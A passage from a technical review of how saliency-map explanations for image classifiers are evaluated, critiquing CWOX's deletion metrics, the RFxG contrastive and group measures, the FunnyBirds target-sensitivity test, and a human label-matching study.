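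It is also unclear how often the fill-in would change a ranking in practice. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur, noise and other substitutes for black pixels and reported consistent trends. But they compared only five explainers for each network, and the best and worst scores were far apart. The two-stage method's lead over one-stage A on CDROP is only 7% to 8% with RISE, so a different fill-in could plausibly matter more in that comparison.

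Researchers still use deletion in 2026, usually with extra checks. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fill-ins. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports both ordinary deletion and ROAD, and for ROAD it removes pixels starting from the most relevant and, separately, from the least relevant. The second order is a useful control because if the prediction collapses in both cases, the damage to the picture is probably responsible. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of extremely large images, uses deletion but warns that it can reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* compares each deletion with a random deletion of the same amount.

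No published study seems to have applied any of these checks to CWOX. Most would take little compute because they need no retraining. They only require rerunning the classifier using the same heatmaps with other fill-ins, in the reverse order, or with random patches of the same size and shape.

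## Measures for questions about groups and classes

CAUC and CDROP don't test the first stage of CWOX, which compares whole clusters. Elisha and colleagues (posted November 2025, published at AAAI 2026) sort the questions a saliency map can answer into kinds and propose measures for four of them. They also criticise CAUC and CDROP. Part of the criticism is valid, but their own measures have problems at least as serious.

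### A grid of questions

The RFxG ("reference frame × granularity") taxonomy classifies explanations by two properties of the question they answer. The *reference frame* is whether the question is about one answer ("why husky?") or a comparison of two ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The *granularity* is whether it is about a class or a group of classes ("why dog?"). A question can also mix levels by comparing a class with the rest of its group.

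A heatmap without a stated question is easy to misread. In an example from Elisha and colleagues, a map that highlights fur texture could help explain why a photograph shows a husky rather than a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it shows a dog rather than a cat.

They cite CWOX as both a contrastive method and a group-level method, but don't place its two stages in the grid. The next table shows where each stage fits.

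| Question | Example | Where CWOX answers it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this class? | Why cowboy hat? | Second stage, for a class alone in its cluster | Ordinary deletion test |
| Why this class and not that one? | Why cello and not violin? | Second stage, in a cluster of two | CCS |
| Why this class and not the rest of its group? | Why banjo and not the two guitars? | Second stage, in a larger cluster | CGC |
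| Why this group? | Why screwdriver or syringe? | First stage, when there is only one cluster | PGS |
| Why this group and not that one? | Why cello or violin and not the guitar cluster? | First stage, when there are several clusters | CGS |

The groups come from different sources, however. Elisha and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, merging neighbouring groups so that each had at least five classes. Their "car" group has ten, including sports car, limousine, jeep and ambulance. A person might ask "why car and not truck?", but hardly anyone would ask "why screwdriver or syringe?" without first knowing that GoogLeNet confuses the two. WordNet also places them far apart, so measures that use its groups would miss some of the comparisons CWOX was designed to make.

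### The case against CAUC and CDROP

Elisha and colleagues object that the threshold for salient pixels, half the heatmap's maximum, assumes a map with many zeros. Maps for transformers are often dense, so the test may delete only a small part of what they highlight. The objection is sound, but the problem arises because one very bright spot can leave few other pixels above half the maximum, not because the map lacks zeros.

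They also object, correctly, that the contrastive score is hard to interpret because it multiplies probabilities. A score of 0.22 can result from probabilities of 0.40 for "cello" and 0.45 for "violin", or from 0.22 for "cello" and 0 for "violin". "Violin" is slightly more probable in the first case, and "cello" is clearly more probable in the second.

Their remaining objection is that the product penalises heatmaps when the foil starts with a low probability, producing "misleadingly low CAUC values". But a low CAUC is good, as their own results table indicates, so the product would reward these heatmaps. They also say a good map suppresses the foil, but deleting the evidence for "cello" over "violin" should make "violin" more probable. The real problem with foils that start low is the one in the cello photograph, where the foil hardly affects the score.

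### Four new measures

All four measures black out the most salient 10% of the picture, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and take the area under the resulting curve. Let $f_k(x)$ be the probability of class $k$ for the intact image and $f_k(x_\alpha)$ its probability after deleting a share $\alpha$ of the pixels. The measure for two classes, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, is

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

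where the heatmap shows the evidence for $B$ over $A$. In the terms used for CWOX, $B$ is the fact and $A$ the foil. Deleting the evidence for $B$ should put $A$ ahead, so a higher score is better.

The others use changes in probability. With $\Delta_k=f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)$ for the fall in class $k$, and a bar for the average over a group, they simplify to

$$\mathrm{CGC}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\big(\Delta_A-\bar\Delta_{G_A}\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{PGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\bar\Delta_{G_A}\big],\qquad \mathrm{CGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\big(\bar\Delta_{G_A}-\bar\Delta_{G_B}\big)\Big]$$

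Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) is higher when deleting the regions a heatmap highlights lowers the score for class $A$ more than the scores for the other classes in its group. The Pointwise Group Score (PGS) is higher when deletion lowers scores across the whole group, and the Contrastive Group Score (CGS) is higher when deletion lowers scores in one group and raises them in another.

The next table compares CCS with the contrastive score on invented probabilities. Each row shows one deletion step, and the last column shows what CCS would be if it subtracted the gap between the classes in the intact photograph.

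| Case | Fact, foil before | Fact, foil after | Fall in contrastive score | CCS | CCS minus starting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cello photograph, bottom of the body deleted | 0.839, 0.021 | 0.400, 0.450 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Cello photograph, whole instrument deleted | 0.839, 0.021 | 0.040, 0.001 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Foil far ahead, useless heatmap | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
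| Close race, useful heatmap | 0.44, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Of the two cello deletions, CCS gives the better score to the one that reverses which class the classifier scores higher, whereas the contrastive score gives the better score to the other. This is a good argument for using a difference instead of a product.

CCS leaves out the starting gap. In the lower rows, the useless heatmap scores 0.85, more than twice as much as the useful one, only because the foil was already far ahead. The other three measures subtract the starting values, and CCS could easily do the same.

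The omission affects comparisons between networks. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), for example, scores 25.07 on ResNet50 and 20.12 on the transformer ViT-Base with ImageNet photographs, and some of that difference may only reflect how confident each network was to begin with. Methods tested on the same network, images and classes keep the same ranking, because the starting gap is the same for all of them.

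CCS would also need changes before it could test CWOX. Its first step deletes 10% of the picture, about twice the salient area of the two-stage "cello" heatmap. CWOX sets many pixels to zero, so the later steps would delete pixels in an arbitrary order. The contrastive version of Grad-CAM that Elisha and colleagues describe has no final ReLU, so nearly every pixel has a rank.

### Which class does the heatmap explain?

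The definition of CCS requires a map of the evidence for $B$ over $A$. In the experiments, $A$ is the classifier's top class and $B$ is the next most probable class from the same WordNet group. But in the appendix, Elisha and colleagues build contrastive maps from $f_A-f_B$, which gives the evidence for $A$ over $B$. If they put such a map into the CCS formula, deleting its brightest pixels would lower $f_A-f_B$, so the best heatmap would get the worst score.

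The map may have been reversed, as the definition requires. In that case, the test deletes the strongest evidence for $A$ last, because without the ReLU the Grad-CAM map for $B$ over $A$ is the exact negative of the map for $A$ over $B$. CCS would mostly measure how long the top class keeps its lead. A reversed ordinary saliency map for $A$ could also score well, because the test would black out the background before the object. The measure would then partly reward finding the object, which a contrastive measure is supposed to avoid.

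### Scores that exceed their own limits

The published group scores don't fit the printed formulas. The probabilities of the classes in a group add up to at most 1. PGS averages the falls in probability over at least five classes, so it can't exceed one fifth, or 20 if the scores are percentages. For the ten-class "car" group, the limit is 10. Yet PGS ranges from 26.29 to 46.57 across the tables from Elisha and colleagues. CGS also has a limit of 20 for full groups, but it reaches about 36.

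One possible explanation is that they added up the classes instead of averaging them. Their appendix does this when it adapts explainers to groups, and a sum could reach 100. Correcting this might well leave the ranking of methods unchanged, but a sum gives more weight to images from large groups.

The CGC scores look too low. IIA, for example, scores 5.38 on ResNet50. Half the fall in the predicted class's probability should make up most of this score, because the average over the rest of the group is usually small. A score of 5.38 would then mean that the class typically lost perhaps 10 to 25 percentage points while the test blacked out between 10% and 90% of the picture. IIA averaged 11.41 in the ordinary deletion test on the same network and dataset, which suggests a much larger fall for any class that started with most of the probability. The results are hard to reconcile, even though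 the two tests use different maps. The code linked in the paper could settle what the measures computed and the direction of the CCS map.

These problems also undermine the paper's conclusions about which questions are harder. Scores were higher on PGS and CGS than on CCS and CGC, and Elisha and colleagues infer that groups are easier to explain than single classes. They also infer that one foil is easier to handle than a whole group, because CCS scores were higher than CGC scores. But the measures use different scales, so comparing their scores can't show which question is harder. Only CCS includes the starting gap, and CGC and CGS halve a sum of two terms, while PGS has no such factor. Elisha and colleagues also don't say how they chose the second group for CGS, and a distant group would make the test easier.

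### Does IIA's rank discredit CDROP?

Elisha and colleagues tested nine methods on two convolutional networks and two transformers, using photographs from ImageNet, COCO and VOC. They applied five methods to each network, and only IIA was used on both types. The three collections are less varied than they sound, because the researchers selected COCO and VOC photographs that overlapped with ImageNet's classes and used ViT-Base's top prediction as the correct label.

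IIA came first on all four new measures for every network and collection. The next table gives the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, with CAUC in thousandths and CDROP in hundredths. Lower scores are better for CAUC, and higher scores for the other measures.

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | CAUC | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.4 | 3.16 | 7.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.5 | 3.29 | 8.15 |
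| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.6 | 3.22 | 8.40 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.9 | 3.46 | 5.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.5 | 3.35 | 7.54 |

Elisha and colleagues find it surprising that IIA ranks third on CDROP, because IIA's maps look focused and contrastive. They suggest that CDROP does not reflect how well such maps separate classes, and they treat the discrepancy as support for replacing CDROP with CCS and CGC.

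The argument assumes that IIA is the best method. Much of the evidence for that comes from the new measures, whose validity is in dispute. CAUC and ordinary deletion agree with them, but Elisha and colleagues reject CAUC as unsound, and ordinary deletion ignores the foil. A heatmap's focused look is not evidence that the network used those pixels. Three of the paper's four authors, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, also helped create IIA. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent test before using IIA's rank to judge a measure.

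CDROP's penalty applies to maps with large salient areas, so a sparse map should benefit. Their suggestion that CDROP may penalise sparse maps is therefore also backwards.

A stronger version of their complaint is that the penalty stops shrinking once the salient area falls to 5% of the picture. A map with 1% of its pixels above the threshold gets the same penalty as one with 5%, but deleting those pixels removes far less of the evidence, so the score may fall less. If IIA's maps are that concentrated, CDROP could be underrating them. A small area isn't always a handicap, though, since RISE had the smallest salient areas of the base explainers that Xie and colleagues compared and also the highest CDROP. Nobody has published the size of the salient areas in IIA's maps. It is also unclear whether Elisha and colleagues computed CDROP on the contrastive maps they used for CCS or on ordinary ones.

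A study with people could supply some outside evidence, but the paper reports no such study, although its full title includes the phrase "Cognitive Human Aligned Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework". The alignment consists of choosing questions that users might plausibly ask, with support from Miller's survey. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, published at the same conference, collected people's judgements of explanations and built an automated score that predicts their preferences. That gives "human-aligned" a more definite meaning, although people can prefer a heatmap that misrepresents the network. Deciding between CDROP and CCS requires images for which researchers know what the network should be using.

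### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created such images for *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of 50 species of cartoon-like computer-generated birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A researcher can remove a part and render the bird again, without leaving a blacked-out area in the picture. The training images also included birds with missing parts, which avoids the usual problem of testing networks on unfamiliar images.

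One of the benchmark's tests, *target sensitivity*, checks whether a heatmap depends on the class in the right way. It takes a picture of a bird and picks two other species that each share two parts with it, with no overlap. One species might share its beak and wings, and the other its feet and tail. The heatmap for the beak-and-wings species should put more weight on the beak and wings than the other heatmap does, and the reverse should hold for the feet and tail:

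$$\mathrm{TS}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\big[\mathrm{PI}'(c_1)>\mathrm{PI}'(c_2)\big]+\big[\mathrm{PI}''(c_1)<\mathrm{PI}''(c_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{PI}'(c)$ is the weight that the heatmap for species $c$ puts on the two parts belonging to $c_1$, and $\mathrm{PI}''(c)$ is its weight on the two belonging to $c_2$. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so random heatmaps would score about 0.5. The test uses only pictures in which removing a species' own parts lowers its score more than removing the other species' parts does, so the expected answer depends on the network's behaviour as well as the birds' design. The overlap test that Williamson and colleagues used for CASE checks only whether two heatmaps differ.

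| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients easily beats Grad-CAM, the reverse of their order on CCS. This doesn't refute CCS, because the birds are artificial, their parts are small for a method as coarse as Grad-CAM, target sensitivity uses ordinary maps where CCS uses contrastive ones, and the two methods are almost level on VGG16. But the reversal shows that a method's rank on one measure of class sensitivity is weak grounds for rejecting another measure. IIA wasn't in the test, so the dispute over its rank remains open.

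RISE, the CWOX base explainer that led on CAUC and CDROP, comes last here on ResNet-50, not far above chance. Taking absolute values, which turns evidence against a class into apparent evidence for it, lowers the score of Integrated Gradients on all three networks. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values help identify regions that don't belong to a class. This fits the earlier concern that Grad-CAM loses part of the contrast when it sets negative values to zero before CWOX subtracts the maps.

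Hesse and colleagues warn that FunnyBirds doesn't reflect every difficulty of real photographs, and recommend using it alongside tests on natural images. *ConEx* (2026), which proposes a way to make saliency maps from concepts, still uses the FunnyBirds target-sensitivity test. Another approach arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether each class's heatmap falls in the right cell. This would suit CWOX's first stage better than its second, because it mainly tests whether a heatmap highlights the right object. Hesse and colleagues object that networks don't normally see such grids in training.

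Target sensitivity compares two separate maps, so it doesn't directly test a heatmap of one class against another. Hesse and colleagues came closer by examining *counterfactual visual explanations*, a method that looks for regions to swap between pictures of two classes so that the prediction changes. A sensible swap exchanges matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. For pairs of birds in the same pose that differed in only one part, the method proposed an average of 1.65 mismatched swaps per pair. For pairs that differed in about four parts, the average was 2.75.

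The same pairs would make a good test of CWOX. The dataset randomises the background, lighting and viewpoint, so if two species differ only in their beaks, a network that reliably tells them apart must be using the beak. A second-stage heatmap for one species against the other should therefore highlight the beak, and researchers could count how often it does.

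## The matching study with human subjects

Deletion tests and tests with computer-generated birds check a heatmap against a network, but they don't show whether a person can learn anything from the heatmap. Xie and colleagues therefore asked 120 students to match heatmaps to class labels. The students did much better with two-stage heatmaps than with the alternatives, but the study's design makes it hard to tell whether the two stages were the reason.

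### Predicting an output and matching a label

Xie and colleagues say their study follows the *forward simulation* protocol, in which people predict a model's output for an input. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed it in 2017, reasoning that someone who can predict a model probably understands something about it. In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses both terms this way.

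Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that forward simulation is trivial if the explanation reveals the output, for example by including the predicted probability. Their own version has four safeguards:

1. People study explanations for one set of examples and make predictions for another.
2. They first make predictions after seeing the same examples without explanations, which gives a baseline.
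3. The test includes enough of the model's mistakes that naming the true label isn't a winning strategy.
4. People have to answer every question, so a method can't gain from explanations that cover only a few cases.

In the matching task, a participant sees a photograph, two class labels and a heatmap for each, and decides which heatmap belongs to which label. The participant doesn't predict the model's output, and could match every heatmap correctly without knowing whether ResNet50 labelled a vehicle "ambulance" or "police van". Yet the instructions told participants that the study would assess their understanding by asking them to predict the model's outputs. Nevin Zhang's slides are more precise, listing forward simulation and "our setup" as separate items.

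*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to forward simulation. It showed people four heatmaps for one photograph, without class names, and asked which belonged to the class the network had predicted. With Grad-CAM and ImageNet photographs, people chose correctly 48% of the time when the network was right and 36% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. This task required people to infer the network's prediction, whereas the matching task only requires them to recognise how two heatmaps differ.

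An earlier test by Selvaraju and colleagues is more like matching. They took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, showed 43 online workers a visualisation for one of the two kinds, and asked which kind it depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer map from guided backpropagation, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

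Matching does suit the problem that motivated CWOX, the nearly identical maps for the screwdriver and the syringe.

### How the study worked

Xie and colleagues recruited two groups of 60 students each by email. The "experts" were postgraduates taking a machine-learning course who had trained convolutional networks but had not yet studied explainable AI. The "non-experts" were first-year undergraduates who had never trained a deep-learning model. The researchers randomly divided each group among three methods: independent maps (SWOX), the one-stage contrast that multiplies by an inverse map (variant B), and the two-stage explanation. An even split would have given each method 20 students per group.

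All the heatmaps explained ResNet50's predictions, with RISE as the base explainer because it had led the deletion tests. Participants did the study online:

1. A tutorial introduced image classification, saliency maps and classes that a network confuses.
2. In the training phase, participants saw a series of photographs that ResNet50 had given the same two labels, such as "cello" and "violin". For each one, they dragged the labels into boxes under the heatmaps, then saw the correct answer on the next page.
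3. In the evaluation phase, they did the same for new photographs with the same two labels. They had to give an answer each time, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence from 1 (not sure) to 5 (completely sure).

Each participant completed two rounds, each with a different, randomly assigned pair of labels. Xie and colleagues compare the participants' training to that of a neural network, which also starts with random guesses and improves with feedback if the examples contain a consistent pattern.

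The study used ten pairs of labels, each drawn from classes that share a level-1 variable in ResNet50's latent tree. Xie and colleagues first removed unfamiliar, ambiguous and overly specialised classes. Ten AI researchers then nominated pairs that interested them and voted on the final ten. Besides "cello" and "violin", these included "ambulance" and "police van", "harvester" and "tractor", "folding chair" and "rocking chair", "basketball" and "volleyball", and "acoustic guitar" and "electric guitar". For each pair, Xie and colleagues took ImageNet validation photographs whose correct label was one of the two and for which ResNet50 ranked both among its top classes. They included photographs that ResNet50 had misclassified, and split the full set at random between training and evaluation. They don't report how many photographs each participant saw.

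### What the students scored

The table gives the average scores with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Measure | Independent maps | One-stage B | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Accuracy | 0.45 ± 0.048 | 0.57 ± 0.088 | 0.83 ± 0.092 |
| Experts | Confidence (1 to 5) | 1.60 ± 0.241 | 2.60 ± 0.241 | 3.60 ± 0.237 |
| Non-experts | Accuracy | 0.40 ± 0.075 | 0.51 ± 0.102 | 0.75 ± 0.119 |
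| Non-experts | Confidence (1 to 5) | 1.40 ± 0.108 | 2.80 ± 0.172 | 3.40 ± 0.163 |

There are only two ways to match two labels to two heatmaps, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. If students guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of 0.83 means they knew it about two-thirds of the time, and 0.75 means they knew it half the time.

The advantage of the two-stage explanation is unlikely to be due to chance in which students got which method. It beat one-stage B by 26 percentage points among experts and 24 among non-experts. Treating the groups as independent samples gives margins of error of about 13 and 16 points for these differences.

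One-stage B did not clearly beat guessing in either group, since both of its intervals include 0.5. Yet non-experts who used it were twice as confident as those with independent maps (2.80 against 1.40), who seem to have realised that they were guessing. Because non-experts using one-stage B were more confident even though their accuracy was near chance, the rise in confidence with the two-stage explanation is weak evidence of understanding by itself.

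The data give little support to Xie and colleagues' suggestion that experts can learn more from CWOX than non-experts, which they base on the experts' higher accuracy and narrower intervals. Experts led by 8 points with the two-stage explanation, but the margin of error was about 15. They also led by 5 points with independent maps and 6 with one-stage B, so any real advantage may be unrelated to CWOX.

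Students may also have differed more than the averages show. If 20 non-experts used the two-stage explanation, an interval of ±0.119 implies that their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25, roughly what we would see if half of them matched everything correctly and the other half guessed. Other patterns of scores would fit too, and some of the spread could come from the labels, because each student saw only two of the ten pairs. On average, only about four students per group used a given method on a given pair. Scores for each student and pair would show whether the two-stage explanation helps most people a little or some people a lot.

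### Scores below chance

Both intervals for independent maps lie entirely below 0.5, from 0.40 to 0.50 for experts (the upper bound is 0.498 before rounding) and from 0.33 to 0.48 for non-experts. This is odd, and Xie and colleagues don't discuss it. If the two maps differed only by random noise, any way of choosing between them would be right half the time on average. To do reliably worse, people must be making the same mistake repeatedly, and the feedback during training should have helped them correct it.

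A few misleading photographs could be the reason. Suppose students learn in training that the map with more light on the lower body belongs to "cello", but noise reverses this in several test photographs. Everyone who has learned the rule will then get those photographs wrong. An interval based only on differences between students doesn't account for this, and Xie and colleagues don't say how they computed theirs. If both groups saw the same photographs, the low score in the second group isn't independent confirmation either.

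Page layout is another possible cause. If the correct positions of the labels weren't evenly shuffled, a habit such as always putting the first label in the left-hand box could push scores away from 0.5. The supplement doesn't mention shuffling. Selvaraju and colleagues' result for guided backpropagation was also below 0.5, and they don't explain it.

The low baseline makes the gain from CWOX look larger. Non-experts scored 35 points higher with its two-stage explanation than with independent maps, but only 25 points higher than chance. The comparison with chance is safer until someone explains why scores with independent maps were so low.

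### The red cross

To illustrate the advantage of CWOX, Xie and colleagues use a photograph for which ResNet50's top classes include "ambulance" and "police van". Only one of the two second-stage heatmaps highlights a red cross, so they say it should "obviously" go with "ambulance". Anyone who knows what ambulances look like could make this match without learning anything about ResNet50.

Xie and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they told participants to ignore their life experience and learn how the heatmaps matched the model's predictions. But people can't easily forget what a red cross means, and the researchers had deliberately chosen familiar classes.

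Participants who rely on common sense can still read a heatmap correctly. If it faithfully shows that ResNet50 relies on the red cross, they are right to match it to "ambulance". But the task would give the same score to a heatmap that had nothing to do with ResNet50. If someone circled the red cross by hand, nearly every participant would match the drawing to "ambulance". Conversely, if ResNet50 recognised ambulances by the road surface, a faithful heatmap would mark the road, and participants would struggle to match it unless their training had taught them that ResNet50 uses the road.

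The matching scores therefore show how readable the heatmaps are, and only the deletion tests provide evidence about whether they are faithful. Xie and colleagues have some evidence that CWOX with RISE produces heatmaps that are both readable and faithful. But the deletion scores are averages over thousands of photographs, so they don't show that the heatmaps in the human study were faithful.

Other researchers designed their studies to keep prior knowledge out. Kim and colleagues left out the class names and used bird species that most people can't identify, as well as ImageNet photographs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used random-looking curves instead of images. Each curve contained either a peak or a valley, which determined its class, and participants had to work out this rule for themselves. A heatmap overlaid on the curve showed where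 the peak or valley was. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern, and the answers show why a correct choice does not prove understanding. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Only 12 of these 23 named the peaks and valleys, while nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two named no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule without being able to state it, but others may have learned to use the heatmap without learning what the classifier was supposed to do.

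Xie and colleagues asked participants to guess which features ResNet50 used, but recorded only where the participants dropped the labels. A student who matched "cello" correctly may have thought that ResNet50 relied on the size of the instrument's body, its colour, or the floor beneath it.

### Subtraction or staging?

The study's main limitation is that it doesn't isolate the effect of having two stages. Participants matched labels only to the second-stage heatmaps. Those who used CWOX also saw the first-stage heatmap above the others, but no question tested what they learned from it.

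Xie and colleagues say they left out one-stage variant A because CWOX reduces to it when all the top classes belong to one confusion cluster, and because variant B comes from earlier work. Both reasons are understandable in a small study, but variant A was the stronger one-stage method in the deletion tests. Without it, CWOX's gain over variant B could come from subtracting instead of multiplying.

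The earlier identity for multiplication, rewritten for a pair of labels, shows how much this could matter. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the saliency maps for the two labels, scaled from 0 to 1. At each pixel, let $m$ be the smaller of the two values and $M$ the larger. Then

$$H_A(1-H_B)=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_A-H_B)+m(1-M)$$

$$H_B(1-H_A)=\mathrm{ReLU}(H_B-H_A)+m(1-M)$$

Multiplication gives the same map as subtraction, plus an extra layer of brightness that is identical for both labels. For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 0.60 for "ambulance" and 0.50 for "police van".

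| Method | "Ambulance" heatmap | "Police van" heatmap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent maps | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication by inverse | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Subtraction | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The difference between the two heatmaps is the same in every row, so a program that compared the pixel values could match the labels equally well with any of the three methods. A person would find matching easiest with subtraction, because the pixel is then bright in one heatmap and dark in the other. The students' scores follow the same order, with independent maps lowest and subtraction highest.

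The equations are exact only if all the methods start from the same maps and each label's only foil is the other label. They also ignore any rescaling of the colours. The finer RISE settings in CWOX's second stage could also explain some of the gain. Xie and colleagues don't say how many photographs had more than one cluster. In any that did, one-stage B would contrast "ambulance" with other top classes besides "police van", which would put it at a further disadvantage.

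The study supports the claim that subtracted heatmaps for two confusing labels are much easier to tell apart than ordinary ones. This is useful because a person can't subtract two heatmaps by eye. The study doesn't show that people benefit from seeing clusters contrasted before classes are.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

No one appears to have published a replication of the matching study or a later human study of CWOX. Zhang's 2024 slides present the original findings without new participants.

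A follow-up could vary the parts of CWOX independently. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this with saliency maps and classifier scores, assigning a separate group of participants to each combination of showing or hiding the two. The next table lists similar comparisons for CWOX.

| Groups to compare | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
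| Independent maps with coarse and with fine RISE settings | Finer detail |
| Multiplication and subtraction, with the same foil | The way of combining maps |
| Subtracting all other top classes and subtracting only the rest of the cluster | The confusion clusters |
| Second-stage heatmaps with and without the first-stage heatmaps | Seeing the overall account |

Every group would need the same RISE settings, except when comparing settings. The photographs would need at least two clusters, one of them with two or more classes, because otherwise the one-stage and two-stage contrasts would be the same.

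Such a study would probably need more people, because these differences are likely to be smaller than the one between CWOX and one-stage B. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 participants per condition, which they calculated would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 9 points. With 20 per condition and a standard deviation of 0.2, the same calculation gives about 16 points. Testing more photographs per pair of labels would also reduce the chance that a few unusual ones determine the result.

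To measure the effect of prior knowledge, researchers could give one group the evaluation phase without any training. If these students scored close to 0.83, they would be relying on what they know about ambulances and cellos. Researchers could also replace the names with "class 1" and "class 2", so that participants could learn the correct match only from the training examples. A stricter test would use a network trained to rely on something unexpected, such as a sticker in the corner of every ambulance photograph, so that common sense wouldn't help participants match the heatmaps.

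A computer program could also replace the participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained such programs on the forward simulation task from Hase and Bansal's study. After 16 training examples, a program was right 94.2% of the time with LIME explanations and 82.3% without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants scored 81.9% with explanations and 70.7% without. Training a program on CWOX's heatmaps without the photographs would show whether a simple property, such as the size of the bright area, is enough to identify the label. Training one on the independent maps would show whether they contain a usable difference that people overlooked.

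Finally, researchers could run an actual forward simulation test. Participants would study photographs of cellos and violins with ResNet50's predictions, and only some participants would also see heatmaps. They would then predict which label ResNet50 ranks higher for new photographs shown without heatmaps. Half of these should be ones ResNet50 gets wrong, so that recognising the instrument isn't enough. A counterfactual version could hide the bottom of a cello and ask whether ResNet50 would then rank "violin" above "cello".

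Questions about the first stage would need photographs with several clusters. A participant might see a new picture of a cello beside a guitar and predict which cluster would lose the most probability if the left side were covered. The answer should depend on something less obvious than where the instruments are, such as a chair or a curtain that supports one cluster. Otherwise, people could answer correctly just by recognising the instruments, and the first-stage heatmap would not help them.

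## Whether added layers help people understand

The matching study did not show whether an overall account adds anything to a contrast. The closest evidence comes from experiments that added one explanation to another, changed the order of explanations, or compared contrastive explanations with complete ones. Several used text or tables instead of images, and most measured what people liked or how well they thought they understood.

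### Four outcomes

Researchers who report that an explanation "helped" may mean any of four things.

| Outcome | What a participant does |
|---|---|
| Preference | Chooses which explanation of the cello photograph they would rather have |
| Felt understanding | Rates how well they understand why ResNet50 chose "cello" |
| Correct prediction | Predicts what ResNet50 will do if someone covers the bottom of the instrument |
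| Better decisions | Decides whether to accept ResNet50's label, or which of two networks to use |

A good result on one outcome doesn't guarantee a good result on another. When Hase and Bansal asked people to rate explanations of text and tabular data, the ratings did not predict how much each explanation helped them anticipate the model's behavior. Explanations can also make some decisions worse. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment on text tasks by Gagan Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each of the model's recommendations were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

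### Adding a second explanation to a first

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended pertinent positives and negatives to colour photographs in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*. In their version, a pertinent negative comes with words for what the photograph lacks, such as "makeup" or "bangs". They also ran one of the few image studies in which people saw one explanation and then another.

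Two surveys on a crowdsourcing site each had 100 participants, all in information technology jobs. Each participant completed 24 trials with photographs of faces. In each trial, the participant read a sentence giving the classifier's answer, such as a young male who is smiling, and rated how useful an explanation of it was. They then saw a second explanation and rated how much it added to their understanding of the features the system had used. The first survey used Grad-CAM, LIME and the contrastive method, and each participant saw all six ordered pairs of these methods four times.

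On its own, the contrastive explanation was rated slightly higher than Grad-CAM or LIME. It also added more when shown after either of them than they did when shown after it. In the second survey, which separated the positives from the negatives, the negatives accounted for the advantage.

The ratings for added value are not evidence about which explanation should come first. Suppose the contrastive explanation adds three points of understanding and Grad-CAM adds two, whichever comes first. The contrastive explanation would then add more in second place than Grad-CAM would, but both orders would total five points. Luss and colleagues found that the ratings for added value followed much the same pattern as the ratings for each explanation alone, as we would expect if each explanation added the same amount in either position. To test order, they would have needed to measure total understanding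 after both explanations.

The advantage may also come from the negatives naming the missing features in words, whereas participants had to interpret the other explanations by eye. Luss and colleagues credit this directness. The ratings also didn't closely follow faithfulness. The regions that Grad-CAM marked in the face photographs were enough to produce the original label only 30% of the time, while pertinent positives are enough by design, yet participants found the two about equally useful.

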